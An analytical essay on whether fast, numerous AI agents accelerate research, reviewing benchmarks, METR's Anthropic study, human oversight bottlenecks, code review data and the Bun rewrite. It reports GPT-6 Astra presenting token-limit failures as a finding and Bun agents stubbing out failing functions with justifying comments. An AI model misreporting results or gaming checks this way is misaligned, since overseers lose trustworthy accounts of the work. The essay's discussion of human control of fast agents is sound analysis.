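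Extra attempts help for the same reason. On one problem in *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent's average score was about 31, but the best of three runs scored about 80. A user benefits from that best run only if they can score the runs to find it.

Some agents don't use all the time they have. *1GC-7RC* (2026) gave agents 40 to 120 minutes per task, and OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 stopped after about half of its time on average, most plausibly to save tokens. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined 135 papers that nine agents wrote on open scientific problems and found no evidence that longer runs produced better papers. This result has the same weakness as a simple comparison of chess moves, because an agent may run longer on the problems it finds harder.

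Kirgis and colleagues tested AI on open-ended research. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers on AI and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for model use. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, one of the agent's papers got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

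The agents did all the engineering without help, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, but they lacked judgment about which experiments were worth doing. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts later criticised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

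The original authors had worked on their questions for months, so the agents and the humans did not have equal time. But both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped. The evidence is limited to two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan, who worked on the study, are prominent critics of the argument from speed. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, but stronger models have come out since.

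### Two tests of judgment today

Epoch AI tested newer models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that six models attempted 11 tasks in the October 2026 round. The tasks included designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and Epoch graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these results if an employee had submitted it.

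A partial score can be worth little, as one mistake by GPT-6 Astra shows. It ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens to return an answer in 22% of the runs. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. To avoid being misled, anyone using the report would have had to notice that the token limit caused the failures.

A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, much higher than October's best score. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two models are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

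These last two habits weaken the argument that speed improves quality, because a fast worker benefits from extra drafts only if it writes them and can tell which is best.

Results in theoretical physics are very different. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from experts in fields such as quantum field theory and cosmology. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring field considerably longer. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code execution, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3. Each agent attempted the set only once, so another run might give a slightly different score.

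GPT-6 Astra produced about 18,400 tokens per problem. At 54 tokens per second, it would need less than six minutes to write them, plus whatever time its searches and programs took. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of the model's answers wrong, but later found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. On these calculations, the AI's judgment seems at least equal to an expert's.

The physics problems came with the hardest choices already made. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a researcher applies known techniques to extend an existing result. Before calculating anything, a physicist has to construct a theory, decide what question to ask about it and turn that question into a calculation. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, agents are not good at this. The agents don't share physicists' taste in problems, and when a problem proves too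 hard, they are bad at finding an easier one that is still interesting.

Grading only the final answer may also hide weak reasoning. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) graded physics solutions question by question. Without tools, five models solved between 19% and 74% of the problems that change the assumptions of a published result. Tools helped four of them finish more problems, but conceptual errors and missing arguments remained.

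The premise of equal judgment already holds for many calculations whose answers people can check. At Epoch, it fails for finished work that involves choosing a question, a design or a main finding. The rise from 65% to 82% in a month suggests this could change soon.

### When mistakes cancel out speed

A fast worker can be less reliable than a slow one and still be worth using. How much less reliable it can be depends on how hard its mistakes are to find and fix.

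Let H be the time a person needs to do a task alone, and assume for now that the person makes no mistakes. The AI needs time a for a draft, a person needs time c to check it, and a share e of drafts contain a mistake that takes time r to repair. The average time per finished task is then a + c + er. The AI saves time as long as this is less than H, which means

e < (H − a − c) / r

Suppose a person writes a report in 60 minutes and an AI drafts it in one. If the person discards every bad draft and writes the report from scratch, r is 60 minutes. The table shows the error rate at which the AI stops saving time, and what happens if the AI becomes another sixty times faster.

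| Time to check a draft | Break-even error rate, 1-minute drafts | Break-even error rate, 1-second drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73% | 75% |
| 30 minutes | 48% | 50% |
| 45 minutes | 23% | 25% |

An AI that is wrong most of the time is still worth using if its answers can be checked quickly. When checking is slow, the AI has to be fairly reliable, and making it faster hardly helps.

The same formula applies to work like Epoch's, where every draft needed repair. With e at 1 and a 15-minute check, the AI still saves time if the average repair takes less than 44 minutes. A score of 82% doesn't show whether repairs would be that quick, because the missing 18% may be the hardest part. Hong and colleagues make the same point about their 65%.

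Mistakes take much more time to fix if they aren't caught early. Suppose nobody checks the reports, and each bad one causes 40 hours of work later, when a client complains. If the person and the AI both get 2% of reports wrong, 60 reports contain an average of 1.2 bad ones, which take 48 hours to put right. Adding the writing time, 60 hours for the person and one hour for the AI, brings the totals to 108 and 49 hours. An AI that writes sixty times faster with equal judgment therefore finishes the whole job only 2.2 times faster.

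If the AI's error rate rises from 2% to about 4.5%, its advantage disappears. Even if it then wrote all 60 reports instantly, it would save only one hour out of 108.

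## A thought experiment about slow and fast companies

Speed and number could matter a great deal in AI research, because fast AI researchers could help build their own successors. No AI company has yet handed all its research to AI, so nobody can measure what it would gain. Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) estimate the gain indirectly in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by asking how much a company would lose if its researchers were slower, fewer and less able than today's. They argue that faster, more numerous and better researchers should bring a similar gain. Ryan Greenblatt wrote most of the post, and the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, published it.

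### The three companies

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median of a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company after rapid hiring | World's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
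| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

An H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and an H100-year is the amount of computation one H100 can do in a year. All three companies have the same number of H100-years, so they differ only in the people who decide how to use them.

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company that runs 200,000 copies of an AI over one calendar year. Each copy is as good as the best human researchers and works 50 times as fast as a person. Greenblatt assumes that each copy needs about 10 H100s, so the copies would use 2 million of the company's 10 million chips and leave the rest for experiments.

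The inference has three steps:

1. NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves in its week. This is Greenblatt's guess, and it makes the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp worth at least a factor of 10.
2. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp also gives the researchers 50 times as long and raises their quality. It multiplies their number by 50, where the step from SlowCorp multiplied it by only 5.
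3. Unless today's companies happen to be at a special point, the step to AutomatedCorp should therefore also be worth at least a factor of 10. Greenblatt's best guess is 20.

The same reasoning can lead to the opposite conclusion. Someone who thinks SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp, because the two have the same computing power, should expect AutomatedCorp to gain little. Someone who thinks SlowCorp would struggle badly but AutomatedCorp would hardly benefit needs to explain the difference.

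The factor of 20 applies to algorithmic progress, or finding methods that get more ability out of the same computing power. AI also improves because companies buy more chips, which doesn't happen any faster in the thought experiment, so overall progress would speed up by less than a factor of 20. Greenblatt thinks a company with a 20-fold gain would probably still make at least three years of overall progress in one year.

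### Speed, number and quality

Greenblatt and Lifland do not divide the 20 between the three advantages, but their assumptions allow a rough division.

They assume that multiplying the number of researchers by n has the same effect as making the original researchers n^α times as fast, where α is less than 1 because people duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. They set α at about 0.7 for the step from 800 to 4,000 researchers and at 0.3 for the step from 4,000 to 200,000. Each increase in headcount is therefore equivalent to making the original researchers only about 3 times as fast (5^0.7 ≈ 3.1 and 50^0.3 ≈ 3.2).

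Greenblatt's factor of 50 for speed includes a factor of 3 because AI can work around the clock, and some allowance for better coordination. Faster thinking therefore accounts for a factor of at most about 17.

Speed and number together give AutomatedCorp about 160 times as much effective labor as NormalCorp, before counting quality. Greenblatt expects only 20 times as much progress from it, because the total computing power stays the same. As an illustration, if progress grew with the square root of effective labor, speed alone would make it about 7 times faster and number alone about 1.8 times, or nearly 13 times together. Higher quality would have to account for the remaining factor of about 1.6. A different rule would change these figures, but speed would still contribute much more than number.

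AutomatedCorp gains quality by copying researchers who are no better than the best people alive. This is consistent with the argument from speed and number, which assumes equal judgment. As in Patel's hypothetical Google, once one AI is as good as a top researcher, every copy is. Greenblatt acknowledges that this gain may be smaller than SlowCorp's loss. SlowCorp loses its few stars, who matter more than the median researcher, while AutomatedCorp mostly replaces ordinary researchers with more stars.

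None of the three companies has people directing 200,000 fast copies, so the thought experiment estimates what full automation would add, but not how much of that gain a company would lose by keeping people involved.

### Objections to the symmetry

People discussing *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* online gave several reasons why the step up might be worth less than the step down.

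One commenter argued that SlowCorp would fail mainly because today's methods suit today's ratio of labor to computing power. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and hardly any sensible way to use them. It can't even do a normal pretraining run, the long first stage of training, because that takes more than a week. If AI research had always had so little labor, training runs would finish in a day and software would do much more of the tuning. A company from that world would still be slower than NormalCorp, but the commenter could not guess by how much. AutomatedCorp would benefit from having more labor, but not from the mismatch with today's methods, which might even slow it down until it adapted.

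Greenblatt and Lifland's post contains a partial answer. It imagines aliens who have about as much computing power as people but are 50 times slower and have only median researchers. An ordinary human company would look to them much as AutomatedCorp looks to us. They could run the same thought experiment, so we should expect faster researchers to help us about as much as they would help the aliens, unless we have some reason to think our position is more special than theirs. This argument for symmetry is good in general, but the aliens' methods would suit their own slowness, so comparing ourselves with them requires the estimate that the commenter could not make. The objection therefore weakens the factor of 10 more than it weakens the idea that faster researchers would help.

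#### Diminishing returns and scarce experiments

If AI companies already have a good balance of researchers and chips, removing labor would hurt them more than adding labor would help. Similarly, a farmer with 100 times less water harvests much less wheat, but 100 times more water on the same land hardly helps. Greenblatt raises this possibility but doubts that it matters much. The computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold from 2012, the year of the image-recognition network AlexNet, to 2025. He thinks this growth rules out the idea that only a narrow range of balances between labor and computing power works, with a shortage of one holding back progress outside it.

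A commenter replied that progress is limited by the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, not by total computing power, and that this number did not grow, since the largest runs grew too. Small experiments may reveal nothing. For example, researchers could hardly have invented reasoning models by experimenting on models as weak as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. If the commenter is right, AutomatedCorp's 200,000 researchers would have no more useful experiments to learn from than NormalCorp's 4,000.

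Greenblatt answered that a company could plan for a final training run about a thousand times smaller than it could afford and do many experiments near that size. He estimated that the company would give up a bit more than four years of algorithmic progress. At 20 times the normal pace, it would make up the loss in about three months. The commenter accepted this as a plausible strategy, but it works only if the smaller models are capable enough to show whether a new method helps.

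Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses a related problem, which is that some methods help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his made-up example, a method makes training 1.1 times more efficient in a run of 10²⁰ calculations and 4 times more efficient in a run of 10²⁵. Some of the progress that seems to come from researchers may therefore come from larger runs, which faster researchers cannot provide. Davidson thinks the effect is small, based on his guess about how AI companies measure progress, and he asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

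#### Ideas that more workers or more thought can't find

Another commenter suggested that 1,000 research groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times. Management would also get harder as groups were added, so this commenter expected a factor of 10 rather than 20. Someone replied that the copies would also be 50 times faster, and that even with α at 0.4, about the harshest penalty they had heard of, having 50 times as many workers would be equivalent to a 5-fold increase in speed. Greenblatt and Lifland use a harsher penalty, 0.3, so their factor of 20 already allows for a lot of duplication. It doesn't allow for copies that all miss the same ideas, because they assume that the company has overcome any lack of diversity.

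Higher serial speed helps less if researchers have to wait for experiments. Another comment questioned how much they gain by thinking longer before each experiment. People learn which experiments are worth doing mostly by running experiments, so extra thought may soon stop helping. Poor choice of experiments also held back Kirgis and colleagues' agents.

Suppose researchers think 50 times faster but still need the same experiments. By Amdahl's law, their project becomes 20 times faster only if experiments and other delays take up no more than about 3% of its time today. Greenblatt's estimate therefore requires the fast researchers to learn more from each experiment or to run many more of them at once, on models that take less compute to train. He does assume such models, expecting that by the time of AutomatedCorp, 100 H100s could train a model roughly as capable as GPT-4 in a week.

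### What AI companies report

A company could test the effect of speed directly by giving one group of researchers an AI model at normal speed and another group the same model at ten times the speed, with equal computing power for experiments. OpenAI's Ultrafast mode would suit this test. Another test could give the groups different numbers of copies. The main evidence from autumn 2026 is instead about how quickly companies' models improved over a period when the models' abilities, the training methods and the supply of chips all changed.

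Google DeepMind reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). AI was automating some parts of the research, but people were still involved. Decrypt reported in October that Google DeepMind attributed the model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

Only weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in the quality and rapid release of its Gemini 4 models. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI now helps the company's researchers design models, adjust settings, generate training data and find faults. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this process runs on its own. His statement and the October finding may both be true, since AI can be important to the work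 without making overall progress much faster, and three of the four Gemini 4 models came out after Argon. But "a major factor" is not a measurement, and AI's help with model design may depend on good judgment as much as on speed.

#### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees, as described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines benchmark results. The index has grown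 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence against the view that a shortage of experiments already cancels out the benefit of more labor. But outsiders can't properly check METR's findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

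The acceleration may also have a simpler cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of forum posts by a pseudonymous writer, notes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. AI agents were still too weak then to contribute much to research. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025, so the same training method may have produced its gains there later. Epoch AI points out that even the 2024 speedup coincided with several changes, including more computing power at inference and more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI assistance probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

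Even if METR's 80% is right, it covers everything AI contributed. A model that suggests a better experiment and a hundred copies that write code overnight both count towards it.

#### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. OpenAI published this loss for 13 of its models, tested on OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and about 0.156 per year after that, about seven times as fast.

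This does not mean that OpenAI's models are getting better seven times as fast. Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. General indices of AI ability show no such break in trend. In December, METR's researchers suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

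Another plausible explanation doesn't involve AI researchers. A forum user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, once OpenAI solved the problem, it could apply two years of human research at once and use computing power that was already available. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research. The explanation also fits Mowshowitz's (2026) observation, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that pretraining had hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. A company that catches up after a long delay will look fast for a while, even if its researchers work at their usual speed.

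#### The AI Futures Project's new forecast

In the AI Futures Project's November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, even the most bullish of them gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

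METR's study of Anthropic influenced the new forecast more than any other source, so the forecast is not independent evidence that AI speeds up research. Lifland and colleagues infer from the study that AI currently makes progress 1.7 times faster, which they stress is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times more productive. Under the square-root rule from the earlier illustration, a 1.7-fold speedup in progress would require about 2.9 times as much effective labor. A company could get that from faster agents, more agents, or a model with better ideas.

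## The human in the loop as the limit on pace

A person slows AI agents down only where the agents have to wait for that person. Whether premise 4 holds therefore depends on what the person has to do, and there are four common arrangements:

- Approving every action: nothing takes effect until a person has reviewed it.
- Approving exceptions: a rule or a program picks out risky or unusual cases for a person to decide, and everything else goes ahead.
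- Watching with the power to stop: the agents work without waiting, while a person follows the results and can halt the work.
- Setting limits in advance: people decide beforehand what the agents may do, and software enforces the limits.

### How many changes one reviewer can pass

Suppose an agent needs 10 minutes to make a change to a program, and a person needs 20 minutes to review it. In an eight-hour day, the person can pass 24 changes. A single agent makes 48 in that time, so more agents would only lengthen the queue. If just a share q of the changes needs review, the ceiling rises to 24/q:

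| Share of changes reviewed | Most changes per day | Agents needed to reach the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 48 | 1 |
| 20% | 120 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 480 | 10 |
| 1% | 2,400 | 50 |

Hiring more reviewers also raises throughput, but it doesn't help when each change builds on the one before. Suppose an agent takes 10 minutes to make a change and a person takes 20 minutes to review it. If every change is reviewed, each step takes 30 minutes, and an agent ten times faster only cuts this to 21 minutes. If 5% of changes are reviewed, the average step takes 11 minutes with the ordinary agent and 2 minutes with the fast one. Faster AI is therefore worth much more to a company that has already stopped reviewing most changes.

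The company loses protection against mistakes. Suppose 2% of changes contain a serious fault and the reviewer catches 80% of the faults in the changes she reads. If she reads everything, about one fault gets through every ten working days. If she reads only 5% of changes, and the filter sends her half of all the faults, nearly six get through every day. The company makes 20 times as many changes, and each one is three times as likely to contain an uncaught fault.

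The filter may well be worse than that. If the agent that wrote a change also decides whether to flag it, nobody reviews the mistakes it is confident about. Nobody at the company has read the other 456 changes made that day, which matters when something breaks and a person has to work out why.

### Oversight at machine speed

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of premise 4. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that requiring human approval for every action usually fails, because either the person starts approving actions without scrutiny or a less safe competitor that skips approval wins. They recommend methods that fall between requiring such approval and relying on the AI's own values.

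Several of these methods work at machine speed because a computer applies them. The principle of least privilege gives an agent access only to what its task requires. For example, an agent that edits a shop's product descriptions can't leak the customer database if it has no access to it, however fast it works. Circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges can stop the work, and a fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state. Formal verification can reject code that doesn't meet its specification. But all of these methods depend on people having foreseen the problem.

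People can audit a system at human speed because they examine it before its release or at intervals afterwards. At the rates above, a reviewer who reads 24 randomly chosen changes a day will find about eight faults in a month. She would probably notice if the fault rate tripled, but only after the faulty changes were in use.

A monitoring program can check each action as it happens, but if its alarm goes to a person, the response is only as fast as that person. If someone at Knight Capital had taken five minutes to respond to an alarm, about 450,000 trades would have gone through in that time. An agent that asks a person when it is unsure also has to wait for the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest making actions reversible, which gives slow overseers more time. This works for a change to a program, but not for a leaked password.

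Narayanan and Kapoor expect a constant temptation to remove human checkpoints and let AI do larger tasks from end to end, but they think poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. In self-driving cars, for example, Cruise deployed more aggressively than Waymo, had worse safety results and lost its licence, which they think is a large part of why it fell behind. A company has less commercial reason to be careful when the harm from its errors falls on other people, and they want regulation to make up for that.

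### What happened to code review

Software companies are a good place to see what people do when they become the bottleneck. Programmers usually submit each change as a pull request, a proposal that a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the program.

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The study could not separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed for all developers in early 2026, so the increase due to AI could be anywhere from 1.5-fold to the full 2.1-fold.

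Reviewers could not keep up. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

By these figures, the number of pull requests that got a written human comment grew about 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the number of reviewers, so careful review per person hardly increased, as premise 4 would predict. The company doubled its output by no longer making every change wait for a person. Both of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions partly came true, since many changes bypassed people and the typical reviewer approved about twice as many changes without comment.

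The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. This suggests that the missing reviews would not have prevented many obvious failures, perhaps because people were already approving about half of all pull requests without comment before AI wrote most of the code. The unchanged share is weaker evidence about faults that take months to appear or code that becomes harder to maintain. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and set no limits on what its developers could spend on it.

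Public code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses review rates at 224 organisations as a rough measure of human attention. From early 2024, people reviewed a steady 80% or so of the changes with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, but this gap disappears when every contributor counts equally, so a small group of prolific contributors probably explains it. Among "fleet operators", whose work shows the most automation, the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. Projects approved such requests faster when they came from outsiders than when they came from core members.

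### More code, but few more releases

Faster coding helps users only if the software reaches them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer a year earlier. The effect of the tools shrank at each stage of the work:

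| Stage | Output after adopting AI tools, up to autonomous agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with new human effort. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. For a single stage, this gives

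S = (a/x³ + 1 − a)^(−1/3)

where x is the factor by which AI increases the incoming work, a is the weight of that work in the stage's output, and S is the factor by which the output grows. With a at one half, doubling the incoming code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%. Amdahl's law is the same formula with an elasticity of 0.5, and for the same weight it would allow output to double. Extra code is therefore even less useful here than Amdahl's law suggests.

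The number of releases is an imperfect measure, since each release may contain more than it used to. But Demirer and colleagues also found that four large app marketplaces had more new apps without any increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. Review can't fully explain this. Either the additional apps are poor or people have no time to discover them, and faster reviewers would not solve either problem.

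Data from companies' internal work also suggest that review limits pace. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found across 718 firms that AI agents made programmers more productive, but that output rose by less than productivity. The agents also made each review take longer, which the 20 minutes in the example above leave out. Reviews involved more comments, and more changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton updated the study in November with data up to August 2026, according to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

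AI companies still rely on people. Human developers review Google's AI-written code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference.

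These figures show why a 5% review rate is out of reach for much of this work. If people have to step in on 54% of tasks, for 20 minutes each, one person can handle only about 44 tasks a day. As the agents improve, each person should be able to handle more tasks a day without working faster.

### One engineer and 64 agents

The rewrite of Bun shows how far one person can get without approving each step. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, consisted of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted it in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude did the job in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

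The rewrite added about a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need a year of full-time work just to read them. Sumner read a lot of the code but relied mainly on three other checks:

1. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate patterns from Zig to Rust, and Claude wrote the results down as a guide for the other copies.
2. At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change itself, and their instructions were to assume it was wrong.
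3. The new version had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million individual checks.

When the agents kept making the same kind of mistake, Sumner changed their instructions instead of correcting the code. For example, when functions didn't compile, some agents replaced them with empty placeholders and wrote long comments justifying this. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours. His workload therefore depended on how many kinds of mistakes the agents made, which grew far more slowly than the number of changes.

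The checks missed at least 19 bugs, which the team later fixed. One came from a line that runs in every version of the Zig program but is left out of the finished version of the Rust program. The code looked the same in both languages, and the bug did not appear in the version developers use for testing.

This task suited the method unusually well, because the old program and its tests specified almost exactly what the new one had to do. A team designing a new product has no such specification, so a person has to judge more of the results. Even here, Sumner accepted the rewrite only after checking that the tests had really run and trying the program himself. The team then spent more time testing it before an official release.

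### Loosening review in stages

Trial and error is riskier in medicine. A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 lets Nolla Health's AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

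From the 101st patient on, the doctor no longer limits how fast patients get prescriptions, and once the weekly samples begin, the doctor hardly limits how many patients get them. Whether the steps are cautious enough depends on the harm a mistake could do. If the doctor finds no serious error in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 cases without one, the upper bound is about 0.6%. That may be acceptable for an acne cream but would be far too high for a drug that can kill. The short list of treatments is therefore at least as important as the reviews, and it limits harm however fast prescriptions are issued.

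### Do people improve the AI's decisions?

A person who slows an AI down may still be worth including if they improve the decisions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, covered 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing between options. Results were more promising when people created something, such as a text.

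Combining a person with an AI tended to help when the person alone was better than the AI, but adding the person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. Somebody who can't tell when the AI is right will overrule some good answers and accept some bad ones. In such cases, an approval step slows the work and lowers its quality.

The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before today's agents, so they provide little evidence of how often people now improve an agent's work. Later research on programmers has mostly measured how much AI helps a person. He et al. list controlled experiments in which AI made programmers 21–56% faster on isolated tasks, and a study in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with the AI tools of early 2025. None of these results shows whether the AI would have done better without the programmer. The argument from speed and number requires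 that comparison, which has to be repeated as models improve.

### When a person delegates nearly everything

The obvious objection to premise 4 is that people can run fast copies too. A tool-augmented human doesn't have to approve each step, and Sumner did not. If he still counts as a person using a tool, a tool-augmented human can be nearly as fast as AI acting alone, and the argument's conclusion seems to fail.

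A person can delegate so much to AI that "a human who uses tools" no longer describes them. An investor who told a thousand agents to make money and checked the account once a year would contribute one sentence and get the full speed of the machines. If he still counts as a human using tools, then by definition AI never outpaces people as long as somebody owns the AI. Requiring a person to approve each step would be just as unreasonable, because then no trading firm would count as using tools.

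One could test whether the person contributes anything by asking whether the result would be worse without them. Sumner clearly passes this test, because his agents started undoing each other's work within minutes and continued until he changed their instructions. But a person can be in charge without contributing to the work, as a taxi passenger decides where to go without helping to drive.

Control seems to be a better test. A person is still using a tool if they can find out what it is doing and redirect it before the result becomes hard to reverse. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on power, because an owner who can't redirect his agents has little power over what they do. Sumner could have discarded the rewrite at any time before accepting it. Knight Capital's staff owned their system but could not control it for 45 minutes.

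On this test, whether a person controls AI agents depends on how fast the agents work. Somebody who checks their work once a day controls them if serious harm would take a week to build up, but not if it would take an hour. Making the agents faster can therefore end a person's control even if the person, the agents' goals and the instructions stay the same. The person can't keep up by reading everything, because an agent that writes 54 tokens per second around the clock produces about 3.5 million words a day, which would take about 30 working days to read at 240 words per minute.

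The objection is therefore right that people who delegate enough can act nearly as fast as AI acting alone. But to do so they give up the checks that would tell them whether the agents are doing what they want, so how much power they gain depends on how well the agents' goals match theirs and how well automatic limits work.

A chief executive also delegates nearly everything, and the company is still considered to be under human control. But the employees who do the work are people too, and some of them will notice a bad plan and refuse to carry it out. When agents replace the employees as well, the executive loses those checks unless the company builds substitutes.

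## DARPA's two contests for autonomous cyber systems

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has held two contests in which computer systems had to find and repair security flaws without human help. In the Cyber Grand Challenge (2014–2016), seven machines attacked and defended small programs written for the contest. In the AI Cyber Challenge (2023–2025), seven systems searched real open-source software. The systems in both contests did not have to wait for people to review their work, but people also could not step in when they broke down.

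A vulnerability is a flaw that lets somebody make a program do something its owner doesn't want, such as reveal a password or stop working. For example, a hospital's program for viewing scans might crash whenever it opens a file that gives the wrong image size. A proof of vulnerability is an input that triggers the flaw, in this case a file with the wrong size. A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw and leaves everything else working. The hospital's patch might make the program check the size before it opens the image.

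A computer can check a proof of a vulnerability in seconds by seeing whether the program crashes, but patches are harder to check. A patch to software that reads medical scans, for example, might stop the crash but also make the software reject some valid scans, and nobody may notice until a doctor needs one of them.

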